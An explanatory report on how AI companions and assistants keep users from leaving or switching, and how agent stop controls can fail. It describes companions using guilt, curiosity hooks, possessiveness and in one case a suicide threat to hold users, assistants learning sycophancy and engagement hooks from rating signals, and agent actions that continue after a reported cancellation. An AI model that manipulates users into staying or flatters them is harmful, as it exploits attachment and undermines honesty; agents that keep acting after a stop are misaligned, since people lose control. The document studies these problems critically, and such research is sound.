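Machines appealed to their owners' emotions long before chatbots could hold a conversation. The Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996, showed a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) describes how attached people became to theirs, even though they knew it wasn't alive.

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports a more direct test, in which 85 people interacted with a robot and then could choose whether to switch it off. People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected. Some participants had met a robot with humanlike manners and others a machinelike one, and people hesitated longest when the machinelike robot objected, so the objection could have an effect without a friendly relationship.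 Nobody in the experiment was selling anything, so it shows a human tendency that companies could exploit but doesn't show whether they do.

In May 2025, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 people $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered at random with either a friendly farewell or one of five replies meant to keep them chatting, which were based on the audit of companion apps. Participants could then leave at once or go on chatting for up to ten minutes.

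The last column of this table comes from a separate study, in which 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
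| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five clinging replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The most effective was a curiosity hook, in which the companion promises "one more thing" but withholds it so that the user will ask. The paper reports that clinging replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, a large multiple because almost everyone who got a neutral farewell left straight away. In absolute terms, the hook added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds.

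In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got a neutral farewell. Both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed.

Anger also kept some people typing. In the first experiment, it helped explain why people sent more messages but not why they spent more time, perhaps because they told the chatbot off and then left. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt had no measurable effect, but participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier and may not have felt very guilty about leaving it.

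The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after the companion tried to keep the user from leaving. They found that 43% of the participants had answered politely and three-quarters had repeated that they were leaving. One person, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

Reminding such people that they are talking to software probably wouldn't help much. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all chatbot users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

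### Would the effect last?

The participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so they may have been easier to detain than people who have their own reasons to leave. On the other hand, they had finished the work they were paid for and had no attachment to Jessie, which may have made it easier to leave. The ten-minute limit also cut short anyone who would have stayed longer. The effect on real users could therefore be smaller or larger than the one measured.

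In the follow-up, the curiosity hook worked as well when people had chatted for five minutes before the goodbye as when they had chatted for 15. But neither is long enough for a relationship to form. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to see the chatbot more as they saw their own companions. An experiment with only one session would miss this kind of change.

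People can also become sadder about ending conversations with a chatbot over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Each week for a month, they asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness rose by about two percentage points a week on average, even though the quality of the relationship declined. The increase was faster with chatbots that sought a relationship more strongly.

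People became sadder about endings even when the chatbot avoided building a relationship, so some attachment seems to come from regular conversation alone. That makes it harder to blame companies for all the discomfort of leaving, though they can still increase the attachment. The effect was greatest when the chatbot was set to be moderately relationship-seeking, which suggests that going beyond that setting can weaken it.

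Clinging replies to an ordinary evening goodbye take up little of a user's time. Suppose Ruth says goodbye to her companion on 25 evenings a month. If her app sends clinging replies as often as PolyBuzz does, she would get about 15 of them. In the experiment, the five tactics kept people for an extra 44 seconds on average, so she would lose about 11 minutes a month if the replies kept working. The social media users in the phone experiment cut their use by twice that much every day once they had time limits.

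The company might gain more if a clinging reply got Ruth to come back the next day, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't follow their participants for that long.

### Do clinging replies drive people away?

Clingy replies could backfire on the company. In the study of the imaginary app, three of the five tactics raised people's intention to quit. A reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm raised it from 46 to 74. People who read that reply or the "I exist solely for you" reply were also more inclined to warn others about the app and to think it deserved to be sued. Some participants in the earlier experiment complained on Reddit unprompted, and one said the chatbot had been "suddenly possessive and clingy".

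The curiosity hook kept people longest, and those who read it were no more likely to want to quit than those who read a neutral farewell. A company that compared these replies and looked only at its own results would keep the hook and drop the arm-grabbing, making its app seem less objectionable while holding people longer.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at noticing when a curiosity hook is manipulating them, but in his own data, readers rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They didn't think worse of the app for it, though. A later summary of the research by De Freitas (2026), also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. So the hook may well stop working on a user who has heard it every night for a month.

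These ratings only record what people said they would do about a hypothetical app. Users attached to a real one could be more forgiving, or have more to lose by quitting. The newspaper readers who refused auto-renewing trials could read the terms in advance, but nobody choosing a companion app can see how it will respond to a goodbye six months later.

### Breaking up with a companion

Ending a relationship with an AI companion is a bigger step than logging off for the night, and most of the evidence about it comes from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews.

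In the worst case, a young woman's Character.ai companion became possessive, insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew no one would die, but the threat scared her enough that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Other companions made leaving harder in less extreme ways. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam had a farewell conversation with her companion that she said "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. A man who wanted to quit Kindroid went back because the characters could wave and move their mouths when they talked. While a third participant was visiting her real boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

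One woman said that her companion on BIMOBIMO would get angry during arguments and block her, and she had to win him back. This quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. Her account doesn't show that the company planned the arguments, but a company that charges by the message would earn more when a quarrel leads users to send more messages.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The interviews can't show how common these patterns are, because the researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people who had posted about their relationships, and let participants choose which excerpts to share. People with dramatic stories were probably more likely to take part, although stigma may have kept others from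 telling theirs. Some of the companions were general assistants such as ChatGPT, which their makers don't sell as romantic partners.

Rauh and colleagues told a companion on each of their five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Linky's companion replied, "Why would you do that?" and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. Nomi's said, "Wait, please don't go!" and added that it would miss them deeply. HiWaifu's made them feel slightly guilty but then described the character walking away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

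All of the five except Nomi had unclear steps for unsubscribing, yet Nomi's companion sent the most pleading reply. A regulator who checked only the cancellation page would have missed the pleading. But each reply was a single message, and another attempt might have produced a different one. A user who can find out how to cancel can also do so without telling the companion.

The apps also give users things they would lose by leaving. Replika, Linky and Paradot give in-app currency to people who open them each day, and Linky and Paradot also give it to users who turn on notifications. All three assign the relationship a level, which rises with use and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". The level works much like a Snapchat streak, except that it is supposed to measure how close the user is to the companion.

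### When staying is good for the user

Some people have good reasons to stay. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier paper by De Freitas and colleagues, people who had just talked to a companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 in a control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports that using a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

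Another study in the review found that texting a companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. Still, a companion may be better than spending the evening alone but worse than a friend the user would otherwise have texted. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which companions took time and energy away from some users' relationships with other people.

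Long-term users often speak warmly of their companions. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said the relationship had improved their well-being. The paper seems to draw on the same interviews as Chen and Hiniker's, so many of the people who described clinging companions probably also valued them. One woman said hers helped her keep taking her medication. A man said his had helped him manage stress, and he had stopped both his medication and his therapy. He was pleased with this, but a company that profits from his conversations now provides much of the support that a therapist used to.

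The effects seem to depend on the person. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which people with few offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and such use was associated with lower well-being. The correlation doesn't show whether unhappy people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people unhappier. Either way, the people most likely to depend on a companion have the fewest other people to turn to when they leave it.

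None of this does much to justify replies that pressure users to stay. A lonely user can benefit from a conversation, and come back the next day, without being begged not to leave. In the experiments, people didn't enjoy the extra minutes more. Flourish's companion offered support and let every simulated user leave.

The one good reason for a companion to question a goodbye is that the user may be suicidal. Some people talk to companions during a mental health crisis, and if someone who has been discussing suicide says goodbye, the companion should check on them and direct them to help. This would justify a question after a small number of farewells, but not hinting at a selfie to keep the user talking.

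### Designed, learned or copied from fiction?

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish why the companions send clinging replies. A company might have written hidden instructions that tell its characters to keep people talking. It might have trained its model on data about which replies get another message, so that the model learned to produce clinging replies without anyone asking for them. Or the model might have picked up the behaviour from novels, films and fan fiction, where lovers rarely part easily.

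Flourish provides the best evidence that commercial pressure plays a part. It sold no advertisements or premium extras, and none of its 200 replies pressed users to stay, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%. But Flourish is a wellness app, unlike the others, and this difference in purpose may also explain the result. Rates also varied greatly among the apps that earned money from users, so the way an app makes money can't be the full explanation. Chai carried ads and sold extras, yet its replies pressed users to stay less than half as often as those of Replika, which had no ads.

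The tactics found in the audit are some evidence, though not decisive, that companies had not carefully trained their models to prolong chats after a goodbye. Curiosity hooks worked best in the experiment but made up only 16% of the replies that tried to keep users from leaving. The two most common tactics, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon and that leaving would hurt the chatbot, were the two least effective. However, needy replies may work better on someone who has talked to a companion for months than on someone new to it, and a company could be training its model to increase subscriptions rather than messages.

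Fiction explains some of the stranger replies. The message about grabbing the user's arm put the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. The Character.ai companion that threatened suicide was made by another user and based on a book character with a mental illness. The young woman hadn't read the book and thought at first that he was a gentleman. Some people also want this kind of story, and Linky has a category called "Yandere" for possessive, obsessive characters. A user who picks one has little reason to complain that it is jealous, but she may still expect it to stop when she says she is logging off.

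Researchers with access to the companies' systems could tell these explanations apart. They could check the hidden instructions for anything about farewells, then run the same model and characters without those instructions. If the model stopped trying to keep users from leaving, the instructions were responsible. Researchers could also compare versions of a model saved before and after training on engagement data. If the model tried to keep users in 10% of farewells before that training and 50% after, that would point to the training. If the rate was already as high before, the model probably learned the behavior from the text it was first trained on.

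Outsiders can do a simpler version by writing one character description and using it on several apps. If the same character pleads on PolyBuzz and says goodnight on Chai, the difference must come from the apps, not the character. This would have improved the original audit, which used popular characters that happened to appear on screen on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai.

The answer matters more for judging whether a company set out to manipulate people than for deciding whether it should fix the problem. Any of these companies could repeat the audit on its own app with 200 short test conversations, then instruct its characters to say goodbye when users do. A company that saw a result of 59% and changed nothing could no longer blame the novels in its model's training data.

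## How do general AI assistants keep users from stopping or switching?

When people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for work, its answers probably end more often with a compliment and an offer to do something else than with a plea to stay. The offer can be useful, but it also removes the stopping point that a finished answer would provide. The information an assistant has stored about its users can also discourage them from switching, because a rival starts without it.

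### How ratings lead to flattery

A model can learn to flatter people without anyone telling it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

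The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.7 on both, with the lower main score because the flattery is slightly misleading. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the plain answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.70, but if they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, by 0.70 to 0.68. Training repeats this comparison over a huge number of answers, so a mild preference among users can become a strong habit in the model.

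Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

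OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, not that they wanted a longer conversation. In its account, OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns after training, when it decides which version to release, but it doesn't say that it trained the model on how long people stayed.

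### Choosing the version people come back to

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI compared versions of its April update to ChatGPT. Engineers made many versions, and OpenAI tried the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety on small groups of users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

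The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH, a new version of the chatbot, was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, which it later said was "the wrong call". The user numbers looked good, and because the release process had no test for sycophancy, the only evidence against HH was the opinion of a few experts.

Choosing models by how often users return can produce an assistant that prods people to keep talking, even if no engineer intends it. Suppose ten versions differ by chance in how often they end an answer with a question, and the questions bring people back. The version with the most return visits will then tend to be one that asks many questions, and the next update will build on that version. But a version could also win by giving better answers, and the number of return visits wouldn't show whether the questions or the quality of the answers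 brought people back.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since few people go back to a useless tool, but heavy use doesn't prove that people benefit, whether from ChatGPT or social media. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may use it more.

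After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user tests look good. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with goals that included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. According to four employees, he wrote that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users.

### When is a question a hook?

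Some questions shorten a conversation, so not every question an assistant asks is meant to keep the user talking. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered an assistant's clarifying questions before getting a recommendation sent fewer follow-up requests. Saving time didn't always help them, though, because they also spent less time checking the answer and were more likely to accept it unchanged, even when it broke one of their own requirements.

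By contrast, questions that show curiosity generally seem to lead people to write longer, more exploratory replies. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found this pattern by comparing similar moments in real conversations, though the results varied between datasets. Such questions could help a student but annoy someone who only wants a train time.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which draws on interviews and focus groups, argues that agreeing with users and inviting them to continue is mostly harmless when they are planning a project, but can prolong their problems when they are seeking emotional support. One participant warned others about "glazing", slang for flattery, calling it one of the "hacks" companies use to drive engagement.

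The strongest link with long conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which analysed the chats of an unusual group, people who had reported psychological harm. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. The chatbot's words may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to say them.

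An assistant's follow-up question is unnecessary if the answer would be complete without it. If a programmer asks why her code stops too early, the assistant can explain the mistake and show the correction in the same reply. Asking whether she would like to see the correction adds a message but no information. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists "interaction padding" among chatbot dark patterns and also illustrates it with a programmer who has a bug.

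### What do the benchmarks measure?

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of dark patterns in chatbots, gave 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other models judge the answers. Its "user retention" prompts are written to seek friendship or emotional support, and they don't test whether a chatbot tries to keep a user who says goodbye. In one, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to says she could really use a friend.

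The judges marked whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship in each answer. On average, it did so in 77% of answers, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. In this test, the models readily acted like friends when people asked them to. But a kind reply to a lonely person could count as a dark pattern even if it told her to ring her sister and go to bed. The models are also old now, and the researchers tested them without the hidden instructions that companies add to their products.

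A newer benchmark, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring obstacles to stopping. It counts "engagement hooks", which are tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. It also checks for eight other kinds of behaviour, including flattery and invented personal details. The researchers started from real ChatGPT conversations, rewrote some, and kept messages that had led at least one model to break a rule.

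Across all nine kinds of behaviour, xAI's Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. All three models date from September 2026. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, had the worst result at 67.3%, so a company can apparently improve a lot if it tries. Grok-4.7 also had the lowest rate for hooks. Because the researchers chose messages likely to make the models break the rules, these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

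Hooks become more prominent as a conversation continues. Huang and colleagues also looked for real ChatGPT conversations in which the first answer was fine and a later one broke a rule. Of the 273 problems they confirmed, 126 were hooks. The news site ForkLog reports a similar result from HumaneBench, a 2025 test of 15 models, in which models nudged people to keep chatting after exchanges that had already lasted hours.

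It is still hard to say how common hooks are, because the estimate depends on which model judges the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged hooks in 49.3% of the relevant answers, while GPT-5.4 flagged them in 79.3% of the same ones. Small changes in the wording of a user's message reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons. Human judges agreed in 19 of 20 cases, which suggests that people can recognise a hook, though the sample is very small. Rankings of models are more reliable than any single percentage, since all three judging models ranked Grok-4.7 first and GPT-6 Astra second overall.

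### Who pays for another message?

As with companion apps, a flat fee gives the company a reason to keep conversations short, since every answer costs it money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $10 to serve. At 5% monthly churn, the company can expect to earn $200 from her before she cancels. If ending answers with questions leads her to send ten more messages a day, at a hypothetical one cent each, the monthly margin falls from $10 to about $7. The questions would then increase the company's expected earnings only if they reduced monthly churn to below 3.5%.

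A company that charges a flat subscription fee might encourage long conversations if frequent use makes its assistant part of someone's routine. But it would do better still with a subscriber who asks one question a day and never thinks of cancelling, so the flat fee gives it more reason to encourage dependence than long conversations.

Most ChatGPT users don't pay. In October 2025, 35 million of its 800 million weekly users, or about 4%, reportedly subscribed to Plus or Pro, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Without advertising, OpenAI recovers the cost of a free user's extra messages only if she eventually subscribes or helps the company in some other way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort" and said it tends to "misalign" the interests of users and the company, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model*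 (2026). OpenAI introduced ads on its free and cheaper plans in 2026.

By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar a year per user, so each message still earns very little.

The incentive also depends on how advertisers pay. In most campaigns, they now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. If an advertiser pays by the click, OpenAI earns nothing from it for an hour of chat in which the user never clicks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* says this pricing ties revenue to user engagement, but a click usually takes the user out of the conversation. OpenAI may therefore gain more from a short chat about buying a tent than from a long one about loneliness.

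Longer conversations give OpenAI more chances to show an ad and more information for choosing one. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that in October OpenAI began testing ads that appear while ChatGPT works on a request. If ChatGPT ends a reply by offering to draw a picture and the user accepts, the wait could create another place for an ad.

*People want to use a lot of AI*, from Tom's Guide, lists OpenAI's advertising principles, which include a promise not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI could keep that promise and still aim for more daily users, as it did in the Code Orange memo, so a promise about return visits would restrict it more.

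### What would Ruth lose by switching?

Ruth has used ChatGPT for a year and wants to move to a rival. ChatGPT has stored that she's vegetarian, how she likes her reports and which of her clients is difficult. This makes it more useful to her, which is a good reason to stay, but it also means that a better or cheaper rival has to overcome a year's head start.

| What ChatGPT holds | Can she take it? | Can a rival use it? | What she loses |
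|---|---|---|---|
| Past chats | Yes, in an export file | Partly, as text | An easily searchable history |
| Saved memories and instructions | Yes, by copying them | Mostly | Anything the assistant inferred but never listed |
| Uploaded files | Usually, since she has the originals | Yes | Time spent uploading them again |
| Custom assistants she built | She can copy the instructions | After she rebuilds them | Links and settings |
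| Scheduled tasks | Only by writing them out again | If it offers such tasks | Past schedules |
| Connected accounts | No | After she gives permission again | Connections the rival doesn't support |

The quickest way for Ruth to move her assistant's memory is to ask the old assistant to list everything it has stored about her, then paste the list into the new one. Anthropic offers an import feature for Claude that works this way. This should transfer most of what Ruth cares about, but the old assistant may leave out details or add false ones, and she can't easily tell if it has.

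Someone who mainly asks questions might be able to switch in a few minutes. Ruth would probably need an afternoon, mostly to set up her email connection and morning briefing again. A small business with dozens of custom assistants could need weeks. Switching gets harder as people give an assistant more work, so this obstacle will likely grow as assistants do more.

Memory can also make leaving emotionally harder. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) argues that a relationship with an AI system that remembers can matter emotionally and financially in ways that a single exchange can't. Character.AI appealed to this attachment in 2025, when its account-deletion screen warned users that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared" (quoted in Shen, Huang et al., 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

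### Does the law make assistants portable?

European law gives users some help in switching assistants. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format. They can also have the company send it directly to another one if this is technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means under a contract or with consent, which would normally cover an assistant's chats.

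The privacy laws of California, Virginia and several other states include a similar right for information that a business obtained from the consumer. These rights work best for what Ruth typed or uploaded. If the assistant has inferred from her chats that she worries about money, that inference probably falls outside the European right to portability, though she can ask to see it under a separate right of access.

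None of these laws requires the new service to import anything. Their drafters had records such as contact lists in mind, and a list of facts doesn't reproduce how an assistant uses them. A more useful law would require services to use one common format for saved memories, instructions and scheduled tasks. These are mostly short pieces of text, so the cost should be modest. Companies could fairly object to handing over the inner workings of their models, but Ruth doesn't need those to move her morning briefing.

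Portability also creates a privacy risk. A file describing someone's health, work and relationships would be valuable to a thief, so a company has good reason to check who is asking for it.

### Why people protested over GPT-4o

Some users were attached to a particular model, which they couldn't take with them by exporting their data. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and people protested so strongly that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend.

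After GPT-4o embarrassed OpenAI in April, the company rolled back only the latest update, even though Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding. So for several months people grew used to a model that OpenAI itself considered too flattering, and some then didn't want to give it up.

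OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Some of the protesters may not have been in this group and may just have preferred GPT-4o's writing or built their work around it.

This kind of attachment limits the provider as well as the user. Experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was safer, yet OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep offering GPT-4o to people who would pay for it. By the end of November, it was also letting customers choose a "friendly" personality. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests. A company that wants to replace an unsafe model quickly should therefore avoid making people depend on the model's personality, even if some users return less often as a result.

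### Do people switch anyway?

Campaigns in 2026 urged people to quit ChatGPT, and users were able to leave. But the service still grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). If many people left because of the campaigns, even more must have joined or come back.

These totals are weak evidence about lock-in. If 1% of a billion users left every month, 120 million would leave in a year, enough to show that people can leave easily, yet the total would still rise if even more people signed up. A campaign that persuaded a few million people to quit would barely change the total.

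People can also use two assistants at once. Someone might ask Claude about her code and ChatGPT about her holiday, and gradually stop opening one of them without deciding to quit. This makes assistants easier to leave than a phone network or a bank. In his Code Orange message, Turley described the competitive pressure as the greatest OpenAI had ever faced, which suggests he did not think users were trapped.

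For most people, habit is probably a bigger obstacle than stored data, at least for now. Companies could test this by offering a random group of long-standing users a one-click transfer to a rival. If many more of them left than in a group without the offer, the effort of moving had been holding them back. If hardly anyone accepted, they probably either liked the assistant or hadn't thought about leaving, and a short survey could help show which.

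## What happens when a user stops an AI agent?

Closing an ordinary app usually ends its work. An AI agent may be running on a company's servers and sending requests to several other companies, so it may keep working after the user closes the window and can no longer see it. A control that stops the agent completely has to end its work on every system where that work has spread.

Suppose Ruth asks an agent to email invitations to 200 clients, then notices that they have the wrong date. She presses "Stop".

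### Where does the command have to go?

An AI agent's text is the easiest part to stop. The agent contains a language model, which writes out the next step, and a program that carries it out. A step may be a tool call, which is a request to other software, such as telling an email service to send a message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which maps the places where someone can halt an agent, notes that if only the model stops answering, the program keeps running and the tool calls already issued remain in effect.

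Once the email service has accepted an invitation for delivery, the agent can't take it back. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts this handover as the moment the action happens, even if the client reads the email hours later.

Ruth's agent may also have given parts of the list to helper agents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains how such work can continue after the program that started it has stopped. Helpers may have messages waiting in a queue, or their own credentials, the digital keys that let software into an account. A reply saying "cancelled" may mean only that one service has received the request. Under MCP and A2A, two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, cancellation is an attempt and doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has ended.

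Shutting down everything connected to the task could also end work that someone still wants. Zhu and Wang give the example of a helper that works on two tasks under separate permissions. If Ruth stopped one task and this shut down the helper, its other task would end too.

Schedules and triggers can restart an agent's work after the user has stopped it. Paying ChatGPT users can have a task run whenever an email arrives, and OpenAI lets such tasks run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day in total. If Ruth has a task that handles client emails, replies to her mistaken invitation could trigger it long after she has stopped the original job.

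The agent also keeps its access to Ruth's email until she withdraws it, and she can't undo everything it has done. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, lists sending messages, making payments and deleting data as irreversible actions. Ruth can send a correction, but some clients will already have written down the wrong date.

### Pause, stop, disable and revoke

Companies use these words loosely, but each can describe a different control.

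| Control | What it ends | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work on the current job, for now | The unfinished work, the schedule and the agent's access |
| Stop | The current run | Later runs and the agent's access |
| Disable | Later runs | A run already under way and the agent's access |
| Revoke | The agent's access to an account | The agent, its schedule and its access to other accounts |

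A paused agent can start again without the user doing anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a technical proposal, defines a pause as suspending work until some condition holds, with an optional time limit after which the work resumes. Someone who pauses an agent at bedtime could therefore wake up to find the job finished, much as a paused subscription can restart and charge the customer again.

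A button's label may not match what it does. Pausing a scheduled task in ChatGPT prevents later runs, which is closer to disabling. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's access to the AI model, which is closer to revoking. On its own, the switch would not recall a tool call the agent had already sent.

### Stopping after 60 of 200 emails

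Suppose Ruth's agent is emailing invitations and gives two helpers 100 addresses each. When she tries to stop it, each helper has sent 30 invitations, for a total of 60. Each has also handed five more to the email service, which hasn't delivered them yet, and the agent can't recall them. The helpers haven't started on the other 130. The agent also has a run scheduled for eight the next morning, when it will email anyone on the list it hasn't recorded as invited.

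| What Ruth does | Total sent that evening | Sent next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the window | 200 | 0 |
| Stops the main agent but not the helpers | 200 | 0 |
| Pauses the whole job, including its schedule | 70 | 0, with 130 waiting for her to resume |
| Stops the run, including the helpers | 70 | 130 |
| Disables the schedule only | 200 | 0 |
| Revokes access to her email | 70 | 0, because the run starts and fails |
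| Stops the run and disables the schedule | 70 | 0 |

No control gets the total below 70. Stopping only the run is the most misleading choice, because nothing appears to be happening that evening, but then 130 more clients get the wrong date at eight.

The table's figures depend on both helpers using the same credential and on the agent keeping good records. If each helper has its own credential and Ruth revokes only one, the other helper will send its remaining 65 invitations, bringing that evening's total to 135. If the helpers stop before recording the ten emails being sent, the morning run will treat 140 clients as uninvited, and ten of them will get a second invitation.

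If the helpers together send one email a second, they will send the last 130 in a little over two minutes. If Ruth takes two minutes to find the stop control, she will prevent only about ten of those emails. She should therefore stop the run first, then disable the schedule, and revoke access last if she no longer trusts the agent.

### Do stop controls work when someone tests them?

Khan tested the controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan recorded when each action took place and replaced the AI model with fixed instructions, so any failure had to come from the framework rather than from a model misunderstanding an order.

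In all six frameworks, an action could still finish after the framework had reported the job as cancelled. Often, whether this happened depended on how the developer had written the tool. In three of the frameworks, cancelling worked when the software could interrupt the tool, but failed when the same tool ran separately in the background. A user who presses "Stop" cannot know whether the software can interrupt the tool.

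Five frameworks can pause an agent to ask for permission before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead while the agent waited for an answer. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came later or depended on the approval did.

Arguably, those other actions never needed permission. Khan leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to decide whether the behaviour is a bug, but objects that someone who sees "paused" will assume that everything has stopped.

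The tests show that these failures can happen, but don't show how common they are. When Khan gave models tasks designed to make the approval problem possible, GPT-4o arranged its actions in the risky way in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Both models are now old. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. Khan also found 13 public reports of repeated actions or failed cancellations. The tests didn't cover closed services such as ChatGPT, whose makers may have added their own protections.

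Khan's fix is a checkpoint outside the agent that every action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, rejects them after a cancellation and blocks repeats. It prevented every failure in the tests and added about a thousandth of a second to each action, so an agent can stop reliably without running noticeably slower. But it works only if the developer sends every action through it, and it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

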